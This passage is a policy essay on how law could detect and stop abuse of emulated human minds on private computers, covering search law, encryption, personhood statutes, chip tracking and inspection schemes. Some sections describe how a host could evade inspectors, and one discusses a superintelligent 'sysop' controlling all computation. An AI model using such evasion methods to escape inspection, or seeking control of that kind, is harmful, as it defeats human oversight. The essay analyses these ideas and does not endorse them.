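Cheaper scanning would make everyone harder to regulate. On the optimistic estimate given earlier, imaging one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. If each microscope's speed doubled every two years, 16 would be enough after 20 years, and they would fit in an ordinary office. Regulators could then no longer rely on a facility's size to detect scanning. They could still track preserved brains, which every scanner needs and which must be fixed within minutes of death to be worth scanning.

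Human reproductive cloning is an encouraging precedent at first sight. Wilmut and colleagues reported the birth of Dolly the sheep in *Nature* in 1997. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) called on governments to prohibit human cloning, but it isn't binding and passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, announced a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence.

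Law is only part of the reason that no one is known to have cloned a person. Cloning also works badly, and few people want it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When Liu and colleagues cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to get two surviving infants. A doctor who tried to clone people would cause many failed pregnancies, and a cloned child would be hard to hide. More people would want emulation, and no one outside could see an emulation running in a spare room.

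Britain banned reproductive cloning but allowed licensed research on cloned embryos, and that compromise has held. A similar compromise for emulation, which allowed scanning but banned running emulated people, would be much less stable. A thief could not use a cloned embryo without a clinic and a woman willing to carry it, but could store a stolen scan file until computers became cheap enough to run it.

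## Whether the law could reach a computer at home

Suppose a legislature has made it a crime to mistreat an emulated person, and the man in the spare room is running the woman from the stolen file. Before he could be convicted, police would have to hear about it, get a warrant, seize the machine without destroying her and unlock it, and prosecutors would have to prove that he hurt somebody. No country has such a law, but courts have dealt with most of these steps in cases about other hidden crimes, especially the possession of illegal images.

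### What a state can forbid in a private house

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The Court held that Georgia could punish people for selling such films, but not for keeping them at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) limited that freedom. Ohio could punish a man for keeping four abusive photographs of real adolescents, because the state was protecting the victims rather than policing his thoughts.

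Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using an image generator to make obscene pictures of children who do not exist. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the pictures at home. He still faces charges of producing and distributing them and of sending them to a minor. The court explained that in a 2002 case about virtual images, the Supreme Court had already rejected all the government's arguments (*United States v. Steven Anderegg*, Law.co, 2026). Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court, and the government can still ask it to hear the case.

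Under these rulings, a man's home may protect him only if what he keeps there harms no real victim. The host would argue that his program only depicts a suffering woman, as a novel might. The prosecutor would reply that a woman really is suffering. The constitutional question would then depend on whether the emulation is conscious, which no court knows how to establish. The prosecutor could also point out that the 2002 ruling did not protect altered photographs of real children, because they affect those children's interests. Like those photographs, the emulation comes from a real person, though she is dead.

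These cases are a poor comparison because they are all about pictures. If the woman is conscious, the man is injuring somebody, and free speech has never included a right to do that at home. A legislature could avoid most of the argument by making it a crime to possess a person's scan file without permission. The *Stanley* ruling expressly left states free to punish people for keeping drugs, guns or stolen goods. Prosecutors could match the man's file to the company's without having to prove that the woman is conscious. That offence wouldn't protect a woman whose file had been lawfully sold by the company to a cruel buyer, so the state would still need a law against mistreatment.

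British ministers have also proposed criminalising some software. The Crime and Policing Bill, which they introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, possess or supply a program created or adapted to produce images of child abuse. The maximum sentence was five years, and police would not need to find any images. A similar offence could cover a script written to activate an emulation's pain neurons and then reset the emulation. It would not cover most of the software an abuser uses, because a kind host also needs to pause, copy and restore emulations.

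### Who would report him

The investigation of Anderegg began in October 2023, when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported images that a user had apparently sent to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and got a warrant for his home. American law requires online companies to report such material when they learn of it, but not to search for it.

A legislature could put the same duty on companies that rent out computers. Defendants would probably object that a company with such a duty is searching on the government's behalf. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) describes a man who made a similar argument after Dropbox reported his stored files. Earlier decisions had treated the organisation that receives these reports as part of the government, but the judges were sceptical of his claim that Dropbox's cooperation with it made the search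 a government one.

None of this reaches a server the man owns, since no company hosts it. He is most likely to be caught through his dealings with other people. The person who sold him the file might be arrested and hand over a list of customers. A repair technician might notice something odd, or the man might boast to a stranger who turns out to be a police officer. If he bought the file years ago, told nobody and never passed it on, the police might never hear of him.

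In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services. Those services rely heavily on teachers, doctors and neighbours who see the child. Nobody outside the home sees an emulation running on a private computer, so a similar service would depend on informants unless it could examine the computer. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers capable of housing such minds.

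### What would justify a search

To get a warrant to search a house, American police need to show a judge a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime there. A message in which the man agreed to buy the woman's scan should be enough. Owning a powerful server would not be enough if thousands of other people own one to run AI models or games.

Police might want to strengthen a weak tip by taking readings of the house from outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a home in Oregon and found that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search and normally required a warrant. The rule applies when police use a device that is not in general public use to learn what they could otherwise learn only by going inside. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone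 now cost a few hundred dollars, so a future court might decide that the rule no longer covers them.

Naperville, Illinois, installed smart meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. In 2018 the court that later heard Anderegg's case held that collecting these readings was a search, because they reveal what people do at home. It allowed the practice because the city collected them to run its power supply rather than to look for criminals. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave police easy access to them.

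Both rulings would make it hard for police to watch every house for signs of an emulation, but neither would stop them from getting one suspect's records with a warrant. The evidence would also be weaker than in Kyllo's case, because heat can show that a computer is working hard but not whether it is running an emulation.

Police can enter without a warrant if they reasonably believe that somebody inside is seriously hurt or about to be, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006). An officer with good evidence that the woman was in agony would want to use this exception. If she were running at five times human speed, a six-hour wait for a judge would mean 30 more hours of pain for her. But the exception applies to people in danger, so a court that regarded her as software might rule the entry illegal and exclude what the officers found.

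### Seizing a machine with someone on it

If police unplugged the computer, they might kill her. Her current state is in its working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An older saved state might survive on the drives, but if the man had encrypted them, the key could be lost from memory too.

Investigators already know how to seize a computer while it is unlocked. In 2013 FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market, in a San Francisco library. Two agents staged a quarrel behind him, and when he turned to look, another took his laptop while he was still logged in. A similar raid could keep the woman's state and the key available, provided the officers disconnected the computer from the network before an accomplice could send a command to delete her.

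Officers should then pause the run, keep the power on, and copy the memory to drives. A badly executed pause could save the neurons' voltages but lose the signals travelling between them. Copying a full state of 3 petabytes at 10 gigabytes a second would take about three and a half days, during which officers would have to guard the machine in the house or move it on a portable power supply. Faster drives would shorten the copying, but a forensic team used to laptops would still need new equipment and someone who understood the emulation software.

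The man might have prepared for this by programming the machine to erase her unless he entered a code every day. Police would need to know that before they arrested him. Even after pausing the program that runs her, they would have to stop any other program that might delete her files.

### Making him unlock the drives

If the machine was off when police arrived, they would need the man's password. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, and American courts disagree about whether it covers passwords. The supreme courts of New Jersey (2020) and Illinois (2023) have allowed judges to order suspects to provide them, while those of Pennsylvania (2019) and Indiana (2020) have refused. Much of the disagreement is over the "foregone conclusion" rule, under which the government can make a suspect produce something if doing so tells it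 nothing new. Judges differ on whether police must already know what is on the device or only that the suspect knows the password.

A judge can jail someone who disobeys a valid order, but usually only for a limited time. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years in jail for refusing to unlock two hard drives, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that he could be held for no more than 18 months.

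In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police, usually with a judge's permission, serve a notice demanding the key to encrypted data or the data in readable form. Refusing is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Unless Parliament added emulations to the five-year group, a man facing ten years for torturing one would risk a shorter sentence by refusing. If he produces some evidence that he no longer has the key, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he does.

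If the drive stays locked, prosecutors lose evidence and the woman might never wake up. They might therefore offer the host immunity in return for the password. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that immunity for decrypting a drive must also cover what investigators find on it, so prosecutors would probably have to give up most of their case. If the aim is to protect her, they should usually accept the deal, although other hosts might then encrypt their victims to have something to bargain with.

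### Proving that somebody was harmed

Once investigators can read the drives, the prosecution would need to prove that the file came from a scan of a human brain, that the man ran it and knew what it was, and what he did to her. He might say he thought he had bought a chatbot, but the price he paid and his messages to the seller could show that he knew it wasn't one.

If the suspect logged everything he fed into the emulated woman's senses, investigators could restart her from an old saved state and feed in the same data. On a deterministic machine, this would reproduce exactly what happened, including her pain, and so repeat the crime. A court should rule this out and rely on the logs and any recorded neural activity, even if that makes the case harder to prove.

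The woman might be able to give evidence herself, at least about the time since her last reset. The defence could argue that the man's editing, or the police's handling, had made her unreliable. A witness must normally be a person who can take an oath. If the law classed her as software, a judge might still admit her words as the output of a machine, like a breath-test reading, but nobody would have a duty to treat her as a witness.

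The defence would want its own expert to examine her, which normally means getting a copy of the evidence. Federal law makes an exception for images of child abuse, which the defence can inspect at a government facility but cannot take copies of if that access is adequate. A legislature could apply the same rule to scan files and forbid either side from running her without a judge's permission. Neither prosecutors nor private hosts should be able to question fresh copies until one gives the answer they want.

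Proving that she felt any of it would be the hardest part. Animal-cruelty law avoids this problem by listing the animals it protects, so a prosecutor does not have to persuade each jury that dogs are conscious. An offence covering emulations of human brains could do the same by defining an emulation according to how the model was built and where its data came from.

### Whether she is a person in law

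The woman would not need the right to sue for a criminal trial, because the state brings the case, but she would need it to claim damages or ask a court to free her. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, did not apply to an elephant named Happy. The majority said habeas corpus protected human beings. The woman has a better claim than an elephant to be human, although her death has been certified and she has no body.

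Lawyers disagree about what legal personhood is. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes an orthodox theory under which anything can be a legal person if the law gives it rights or duties, as it does corporations and ships. Under the rival "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties. A legislature that took this approach could let the woman sue through a guardian without deciding whether she could vote or was still married.

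Some American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's law, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature, local councils and many agencies from recognising eleven kinds of thing, including AI and the weather, as legal persons. Neither text defines artificial intelligence.

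The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this kind. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows that the companion bill became law in April 2026. It also includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains that the state's law only defines "person" for reading the state's code and does not ban personhood.

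| State | Status | Relevant wording | Does it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | law since 2022 | "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects", undefined | probably |
| Utah | law since 2024 | "artificial intelligence" and "an inanimate object", undefined | probably |
| Tennessee | law since April 2026 | "person" excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and any machine | almost certainly |
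| Ohio | bill, pending in June 2026 | AI is any software, machine or system able to simulate humanlike cognitive functions | almost certainly |

In Idaho or Utah, the woman's lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, because nobody designed it. The state would answer that she is a program running on an inanimate object. The legislative history would favour the state. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that the lawmakers behind both statutes seem to have wanted legal personhood for *Homo sapiens* only. She would have almost no argument against Tennessee's list, because an emulation is a software program.

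These laws would not necessarily stop a state from punishing cruelty to her. Utah's list includes nonhuman animals, and Utah still punishes people who torture them. But she couldn't bring a case herself, so she would depend on prosecutors. Under Tennessee's definition, existing crimes against a "person" also wouldn't cover her, so the state's legislature would have to write a new offence.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do more damage, because it would declare AI systems nonsentient. The Regulatory Review quotes a clause under which no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness". An Ohio prosecutor might then be unable to argue that the woman suffered, whatever the evidence. Missouri has a similar bill. Oklahoma's personhood bill passed the state House 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April.

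The Regulatory Review suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or face review if a scientific body reports a major change in the evidence. Either would help, since full emulation at home is probably decades away. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a Utah court to strike down that state's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June. Congress could also override state laws with a valid federal statute protecting emulated people.

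Prosecutors who relied on existing laws instead would probably have to show that an emulation is a person. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery without saying who can be a slave, and it binds private citizens as well as governments. But in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a case brought on behalf of five captive orcas, holding that the amendment protects only persons. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping or human trafficking. Those terms describe the wrong well, but trafficking statutes also refer to a "person". English courts accept psychiatric illness as bodily harm, so an assault victim doesn't need a physical wound but must still be a person.

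Animal-cruelty law would fit no better as written. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers vertebrates other than humans, which excludes the woman whether a judge thinks she is a program or a human being. But a new offence could borrow the method of Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which lists vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. The Act also created a committee to advise on how policy affects animals' welfare. A similar body could recommend which emulations to protect as evidence accumulates.

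### What rescue would require

After a trial, police usually return lawful property to its owner and destroy contraband. Destroying an illegal image protects the person in it, but destroying the woman's file could end her life. Returning it to the company might not be much better if one of its employees had let it leak.

The 2006 animal-welfare law is a useful model for the first few days. If a vet certifies that an animal is suffering, an inspector or constable can take it into care, though they need a warrant to enter a private home. A court can then decide what happens to the animal before any trial ends. For an emulation, a qualified technician could certify signs of distress, and police could pause her while a judge appointed a guardian. The judge would need to act within days, because a pause until the trial could deprive her of years with her husband.

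The court would have to separate the woman from the evidence. Running her would change the data, so technicians could keep one sealed copy of her seized state and let another run. But the sealed copy would be another possible person, so the court would need to decide in advance who could open it and when to delete it.

Police might also find dozens of saved states from different points in her captivity. It would be better for her guardian to wake the latest one first, somewhere calm and with a person she had reason to trust, and ask what she wanted done about the others. Waking only an early state is tempting because it would have no memory of the abuse, but this would free the early copy and leave in storage the woman who had lived through the abuse and might want to continue. Once awake, she might instead ask the guardian to delete her. Deciding whether to agree would be at least as hard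 as any decision about assisted dying.

She would also need somewhere to run. The cheapest option would be to move the man's server to a secure building, since he has already paid for hardware that suits her. Some American states require owners accused of cruelty to pay for seized animals' care or give the animals up, and a court could make him pay for her in the same way. But he could not pay indefinitely, and few police budgets could cover even a week of running a full emulation at present prices, so she might spend most of her time in storage at the state's expense.

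### If the machine is abroad

The man could avoid all this by keeping the machine in a country where running her is legal. Or he could send only the drives, rent a server there, and control her from his spare room.

If he stayed in the country, a court might still convict him. The United States and Britain both prosecute their citizens for sexually abusing children abroad, and a legislature could likewise make mistreating emulations a crime wherever it happened. If he left with the machine, prosecutors would need to have him extradited, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

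Rescuing the emulated woman is harder than convicting the man running her. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make a provider subject to US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. That could give them a copy of the woman but would not stop the instance already running. A legislature would have to give courts the power to order the provider to pause her, and a foreign company with no American business could ignore such an order.

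Police might try to pause her remotely. Since 2016, US federal judges have been able to authorise remote searches of computers whose location a suspect has hidden. In 2021 a judge in Texas let the FBI change what ran on private machines, by removing hackers' back doors from hundreds of servers without asking the owners first. Those servers were in the United States, and doing the same to a machine in another country could violate that country's sovereignty. A failed attempt would also alert the man, who could then move or delete her.

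A court at home could also order him to pause the instance himself and return every copy, then jail him for contempt if he refused. The order would work only while the court could detain him, and he could still return one copy while keeping another.

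## Inspecting hardware for emulated people

Every investigation in the last section began with a tip, such as a seller's customer list or a boast to a stranger who reported it. If nobody has a reason to suspect the man, the state can find the woman only by examining computers. What an inspector learns depends on how closely they can look.

| What the inspector observes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
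|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | who owns enough memory to hold an emulation | whether they run one |
| Electricity and heat | that a computer is working hard | what it is working on |
| Network traffic | that a very large file has arrived | what an encrypted file contains, and anything that stays on one machine |
| Pattern of computation | that the work resembles a brain model | whether the brain is a person's |
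| Program and data | that the model came from a human scan, perhaps whose | what she feels |
| Mental state | activity that accompanies distress in living people | whether the model is conscious at all |

The coarse methods work well for detecting an uncompressed emulation, because few people can buy 20,000 chips or draw 14 megawatts unnoticed, but they work badly for a compressed one running on fifteen H100s. Those chips draw about 10.5 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car draws while charging at home. Running constantly, they would use almost nine times as much electricity as an average American household. The power company might notice, but somebody renting out AI chips from a garage would use just as much. The model would take up at most 1.2 terabytes, about as much as ten large video games, and would download in under three hours on a fast home connection.

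An inspector could learn more from a chip's performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is. AI training keeps the circuits designed for AI busy, while an uncompressed brain model barely uses them. But an emulated mouse would produce a similar pattern on fewer chips, and a compact network trained to copy the woman would look like ordinary AI. A host who knew what inspectors looked for could also disguise the pattern by running useless arithmetic alongside the emulation.

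Reading the program and its data would reveal much more. An inspector could see a virtual body, a list of cell types and billions of neurons wired as they are in a human brain. If the company had registered a fingerprint of the woman's wiring, the inspector could identify her. The fingerprint would have to describe the wiring as a whole, because an ordinary checksum, a short number calculated from every bit of a file, would no longer match if the man altered a single synapse.

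An inspector could look for the usual emulation software and ask the owner to explain anything unfamiliar, though this would burden people who run strange but innocent programs. Some people object that no inspector could reliably classify programs, because of a result in computer science called Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some particular way, unless all programs do or none do. This rules out a perfect detector, but an imperfect one can still be useful, as virus scanners are.

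### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradley and Saad, who invented the story of Emma, proposed a way in 2022 to tell what a digital mind is feeling and to stop it from suffering. They call it Access, Monitor, Prevent, and it has three steps:

1. **Access.** Before building an advanced digital system, the developer checks whether a series of small replacements could turn a normally functioning human into that system without changing how the parts work together. No replacement may cover more than a tenth of the system. Nobody has to carry out the series, as long as the laws of nature would allow it.
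2. **Monitor.** The developer works out which internal states the system is likely to enter and compares them with the states that accompany suffering in humans.
3. **Prevent.** The developer keeps the system out of those states, either by controlling what it senses or by changing how it responds.

Nobody may build a system that fails the first step, because its feelings would be unknowable.

That step relies on a companion to Chalmers's replacement argument. Suppose that silicon would give the woman very different experiences from those her neurons gave her, so that a red apple looked green. At some point in the series of replacements, the apple would have to start looking green. An engineer could connect the old and new parts at that point and switch back and forth between them. The apple would look red, then green, then red again, while she kept calmly reporting a red apple, because the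 signals in the rest of her brain would be the same either way. Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice this. They conclude that a system that passes the test has experiences similar to a human's, if it is conscious at all.

The argument requires less than full functionalism, since it applies only to systems that such a series could reach. It still won't persuade supporters of integrated information theory, who could say that the flicker would go unnoticed.

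If the argument works, it suits emulation especially well, because a faithful emulation has a human at the other end of the series. A language model or a chess program has no such counterpart, so the method can't be used to infer what either might feel. Bradley and Saad therefore see a moral reason to prefer emulation to other routes to advanced AI, though AI companies have continued with machine learning.

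The method is hard to apply even with a willing developer. The rule forbids creating intermediate minds until they have passed the check, so the developer can't build them to test them and has to rely on theory. An emulation with half its synapses deleted might not match any normally functioning human, in which case the method would forbid building it. If somebody built it anyway, an inspector would have no reliable way to interpret its activity. Bradley and Saad mention a stricter version that would allow only states known to be free of suffering, which would be safer for a model with small faults.

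If applied strictly, the rule would also stop the woman from grieving when she learned that her husband had died. The developer couldn't just remove her capacity for pain, because the emulation would no longer correspond to a normal human. Bradley and Saad consider allowing some suffering in a worthwhile life if the sufferer benefits from it, but they note that moral theories differ on which suffering is acceptable.

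None of this helps the woman in the spare room, because the man would have to carry out every step himself. The company could use the method to look after her, and any host that adopted it would reduce suffering. But a torturer could also use a program that recognises distress in her neural activity to learn which of his methods worked best.

A government might try to take the choice away from him by requiring every chip to contain a suffering detector. On a 20,000-chip machine, each chip holds only a small part of her brain, so no single chip could detect a pattern that identified pain across the whole brain. The detector would have to collect data from all the chips through software that the man controls. A detector would be easier to build into a single home machine that held the entire model, but manufacturers would first have to know what to look for in models that nobody has yet made.

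### Tracking chips and the people who rent them

The United States is close to requiring location checks on advanced AI chips, for reasons unrelated to emulation. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling these chips to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the chips might have to contact a server periodically, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

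In early December 2026, the bill was not yet law but had cleared its main obstacles. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track a chip under the draft: inspecting the facility, accepting a statement from the company, or making the chip answer a "ping". A ping works because signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives the chip's signed reply two milliseconds after sending a message, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply could mean that the chip is distant or just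 that the connection is bad.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require many of the firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location, which weakens the association's objection.

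The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that location pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is a fair defence, because the pings show only roughly where a chip is, but for the same reason they can't reveal an emulated person. The bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to an American host who bought his chips in the United States.

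Two other parts of the bill would be more useful models. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. She thinks this record should be compulsory. She also wants inspections to be random rather than "periodic", as the bill has them, because periodic inspections would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Random visits would matter even more with emulations, because a host can pause an emulation and unplug its drives in minutes.

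The other part concerns what chips compute. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to study "workload verification", or ways to check what work a chip is doing. An inspector looking for emulations would need a similar method, though a study is far from a working system.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how such a system might work for AI training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the neural network it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask their owner for training records that matched the fingerprints. The owner of an emulation machine could also have to show which program and data produced each fingerprint. This might work in a data centre with thousands of registered chips, but it would work less well in a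 house with one server, which the inspector might never sample and whose owner could buy an older chip that doesn't store fingerprints.

Checks by cloud providers would help most in the years before people can run emulations at home. A customer who wanted 20,000 chips would probably have to rent them, and the provider could demand proof that a trustee had approved the scan file. Governments are beginning to restrict who can rent large clusters. Eastland describes a US rule from November 2026 as a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using clusters that could train advanced AI. The check would fail if a customer falsely described the job as a weather model and the provider had no right to inspect it.

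Governments could also pay people for information. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). A similar reward could persuade a repair technician or the seller of a stolen scan to report what they know, and nobody would have to monitor innocent people's computers.

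### Why AI thresholds would miss her

Laws on advanced AI often apply above a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Neither law would count the operations used to run an emulated person, because starting a person from a scan file isn't training. Even if running counted, a compact model of the woman that needed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the EU's threshold. A full emulation that updated synapses only when spikes arrived could reach it in about a year.

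Rules based on a machine's computing power could miss even the full version. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Twenty thousand H100s would have been exempt because they reach only about 2 × 10¹⁹, even counting the circuits designed for AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Legislators chose these thresholds to find AI systems powerful enough to endanger the public. Emulated people need protection regardless of how powerful they are, so a law to protect them would have to depend on where a model's data came from. The law could also use memory capacity to decide which machines to register. A one-terabyte threshold would cover machines that can hold the compact model, but also the newer eight-chip AI servers.

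### False alarms

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 million private machines can run an emulation and that 1,000 of their owners abuse one. An automated detector that catches 99 percent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other owners would find 990 abusers and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Police who searched every flagged home would enter about a hundred innocent households for each abuser they found.

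A detector this good would still be too weak to justify a search by itself. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. Adding a second, independent test with the same error rates would also help, since both tests together would flag about 980 abusers and 100 innocent people. But the tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a student who ran a fly's brain at home might set off both.

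The same detector works much better if police have already narrowed the search. Suppose they find a trafficker's records with 10,000 names, 500 of them abusers. The detector would flag 495 of the abusers and about ten innocent people. A flag would be good evidence against someone on the list, but the detector wouldn't help find the other 500 abusers, who aren't on it.

The assumed 99 percent is also generous, because abusers would try to evade the detector. People holding a stolen scan would study how it works, while people who play violent games or run AI models have no reason to hide from it. Over time, the detector might catch fewer abusers but flag just as many innocent people.

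### Inspecting everybody

One participant in the 2011 forum thread on torturing emulated people proposed an association, open to anyone, whose members could inspect each other's computers without warning. Members would deal only with other members and expel anyone caught mistreating an emulation. They would also use violence to stop outsiders from acquiring the technology.

A critic asked readers to imagine a similar association for preventing child abuse, with random inspections of every member's home. Someone answered that government already does this. The critic replied that police need a reason to enter a home, whereas under this scheme everyone would know that an inspector might come at any moment. He was right about the difference, which also shows how intrusive such a scheme is. Most societies won't accept random home searches even to protect children, whose suffering nobody doubts.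 An association small enough to be voluntary would also attract the people least likely to abuse anyone.

Robin Hanson also thought that hidden abuse would be very hard to find without constant inspection. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he considers a world where an emulated worker costs $10 a year to run and earns $100. Many people would be tempted to copy workers into secret computers and keep the difference. His remedy is to let wages fall almost to the cost of running a worker, so that enslaving one gains the owner little. This would keep every free emulation poor, and although it might deter someone who wants cheap labour, it would not deter someone who wants a victim to abuse.

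The most complete proposal in the 2011 thread is a "sysop", a benevolent superintelligent AI that would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. No computation could take place without its permission, so nobody could torture an emulation in secret. But whoever controlled the sysop, or the sysop itself if nobody did, would have the same complete power over every emulated person that the man has over one woman. A flaw in its values or security would affect all of them, and they would have no other machine to escape to.

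Constant inspection can also cause unintended harm. Programs share a processor's fast memory, and an attacker who measures how quickly data arrives can sometimes work out another program's encryption keys. Giving an inspector deep access to every machine would create the same vulnerability everywhere, and a criminal who exploited it could steal the scan files that inspection was meant to protect.

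Nick Bostrom made a more general case for surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion using ordinary household materials. In any large population, a few people would do it, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the destruction. A civilisation that discovered such a technology would survive only if it could stop nearly everyone in advance. He illustrates this with a device that everybody wears around the neck, which sends encrypted video and sound to be checked for signs of danger. He presents it as something a vulnerable world might need and acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it.

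His argument only weakly supports inspecting computers for emulations. It rests on the threat that one undetected person could devastate civilisation, whereas one undetected sadist with a home server might torment one woman. That is terrible for her, but societies already tolerate some hidden abuse because the alternative is a camera in every home. The argument becomes stronger as hardware improves and one machine can hold a thousand victims. Inspection would also be easier to introduce if a government had already built a surveillance system to prevent engineered plagues, because it could simply add emulations to the list of things it searched for. People who feared that the list would keep growing would have a good reason to oppose the original system.

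Bostrom and Shulman would extend protection further, to minds that exist only in an AI's private thoughts. A capable enough AI might imagine a person in such detail that the imagined person is conscious. Their example is a digital actor who plays a character in pain. The performance is harmless if nobody suffers, but harmful if the actor's method creates a separate mind within the actor that suffers. Rules against mind crime may therefore have to restrict what an AI thinks, even when its thoughts affect nothing outside the AI.

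For humans, freedom of thought is close to absolute, partly because imagining a murder harms nobody. That reason does not apply to an AI if the people it imagines can be harmed. It would still apply to the woman, because her emulated brain can presumably imagine people no more vividly than her living one did. A law on this subject should therefore exempt emulations of ordinary human brains. Otherwise it would let the state read her mind and justify it as protecting people like her.

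### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers without exposing the owner's private data, such as letters and medical records. A digital mind would get full access to the machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then lose its memory of the inspection. Its source code would be public so that anyone could check how it worked.

Inspection by a published program answers the ordinary privacy objection better than any human inspector could, provided that the program in the machine is the published one and can read what the machine is doing. The emulated woman's thoughts would also stay private. This matters because any search for signs of her distress has to examine her brain activity.

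It does less to address false alarms. In the invented example, the inspector would report about 101,000 homes and keep no record of why, so police would have to search all of them or none. The inspector could instead leave a sealed copy of its evidence on the machine and give a court the key, so that a judge could review the evidence before police searched the home. That would be sensible, but some private information would survive the inspection, and a guilty owner would know which file to destroy.

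The inspector might also need protecting. If it is conscious and loses its memory after each visit, inspecting 100 million machines once a month would cause 1.2 billion small "partial deaths" a year, in Sandberg's phrase. An unconscious program would avoid this if it could do the inspections.

Keeping everything except violations secret also doesn't protect people if violations are badly defined. A government could instruct the same inspector to report banned books or people planning a protest, and a one-word answer from each machine would be enough to show whom to arrest. Publishing the source code would show citizens what the inspector was looking for, but it would not let them refuse the inspection. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that technology of this general kind could make despots harder to overthrow.

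Splitting control would reduce the danger. A legislature could require a court and an independent body to approve every change to the list of violations, and let any owner test the inspector on their own machine. Those safeguards would last only as long as the government respected them, and the access to every computer would remain even if it stopped. A government that wanted to question a dead official's scan would also probably exempt its own machines from inspection.

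## Encrypted emulations

Ordinary encryption stops protecting a scan file once somebody decrypts it to run it. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. An emulation encrypted this way could run for years without revealing the voltage of a single neuron to the machine's owner or to anyone who searched the owner's house.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

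A toy version needs only remainders. A customer picks a secret key, say 101, and hides a small number by adding a multiple of 101 to it. She can hide 3 as 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 4 as 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. To get a number back, she divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.

She gives 710 and 509 to a stranger who doesn't know the key:

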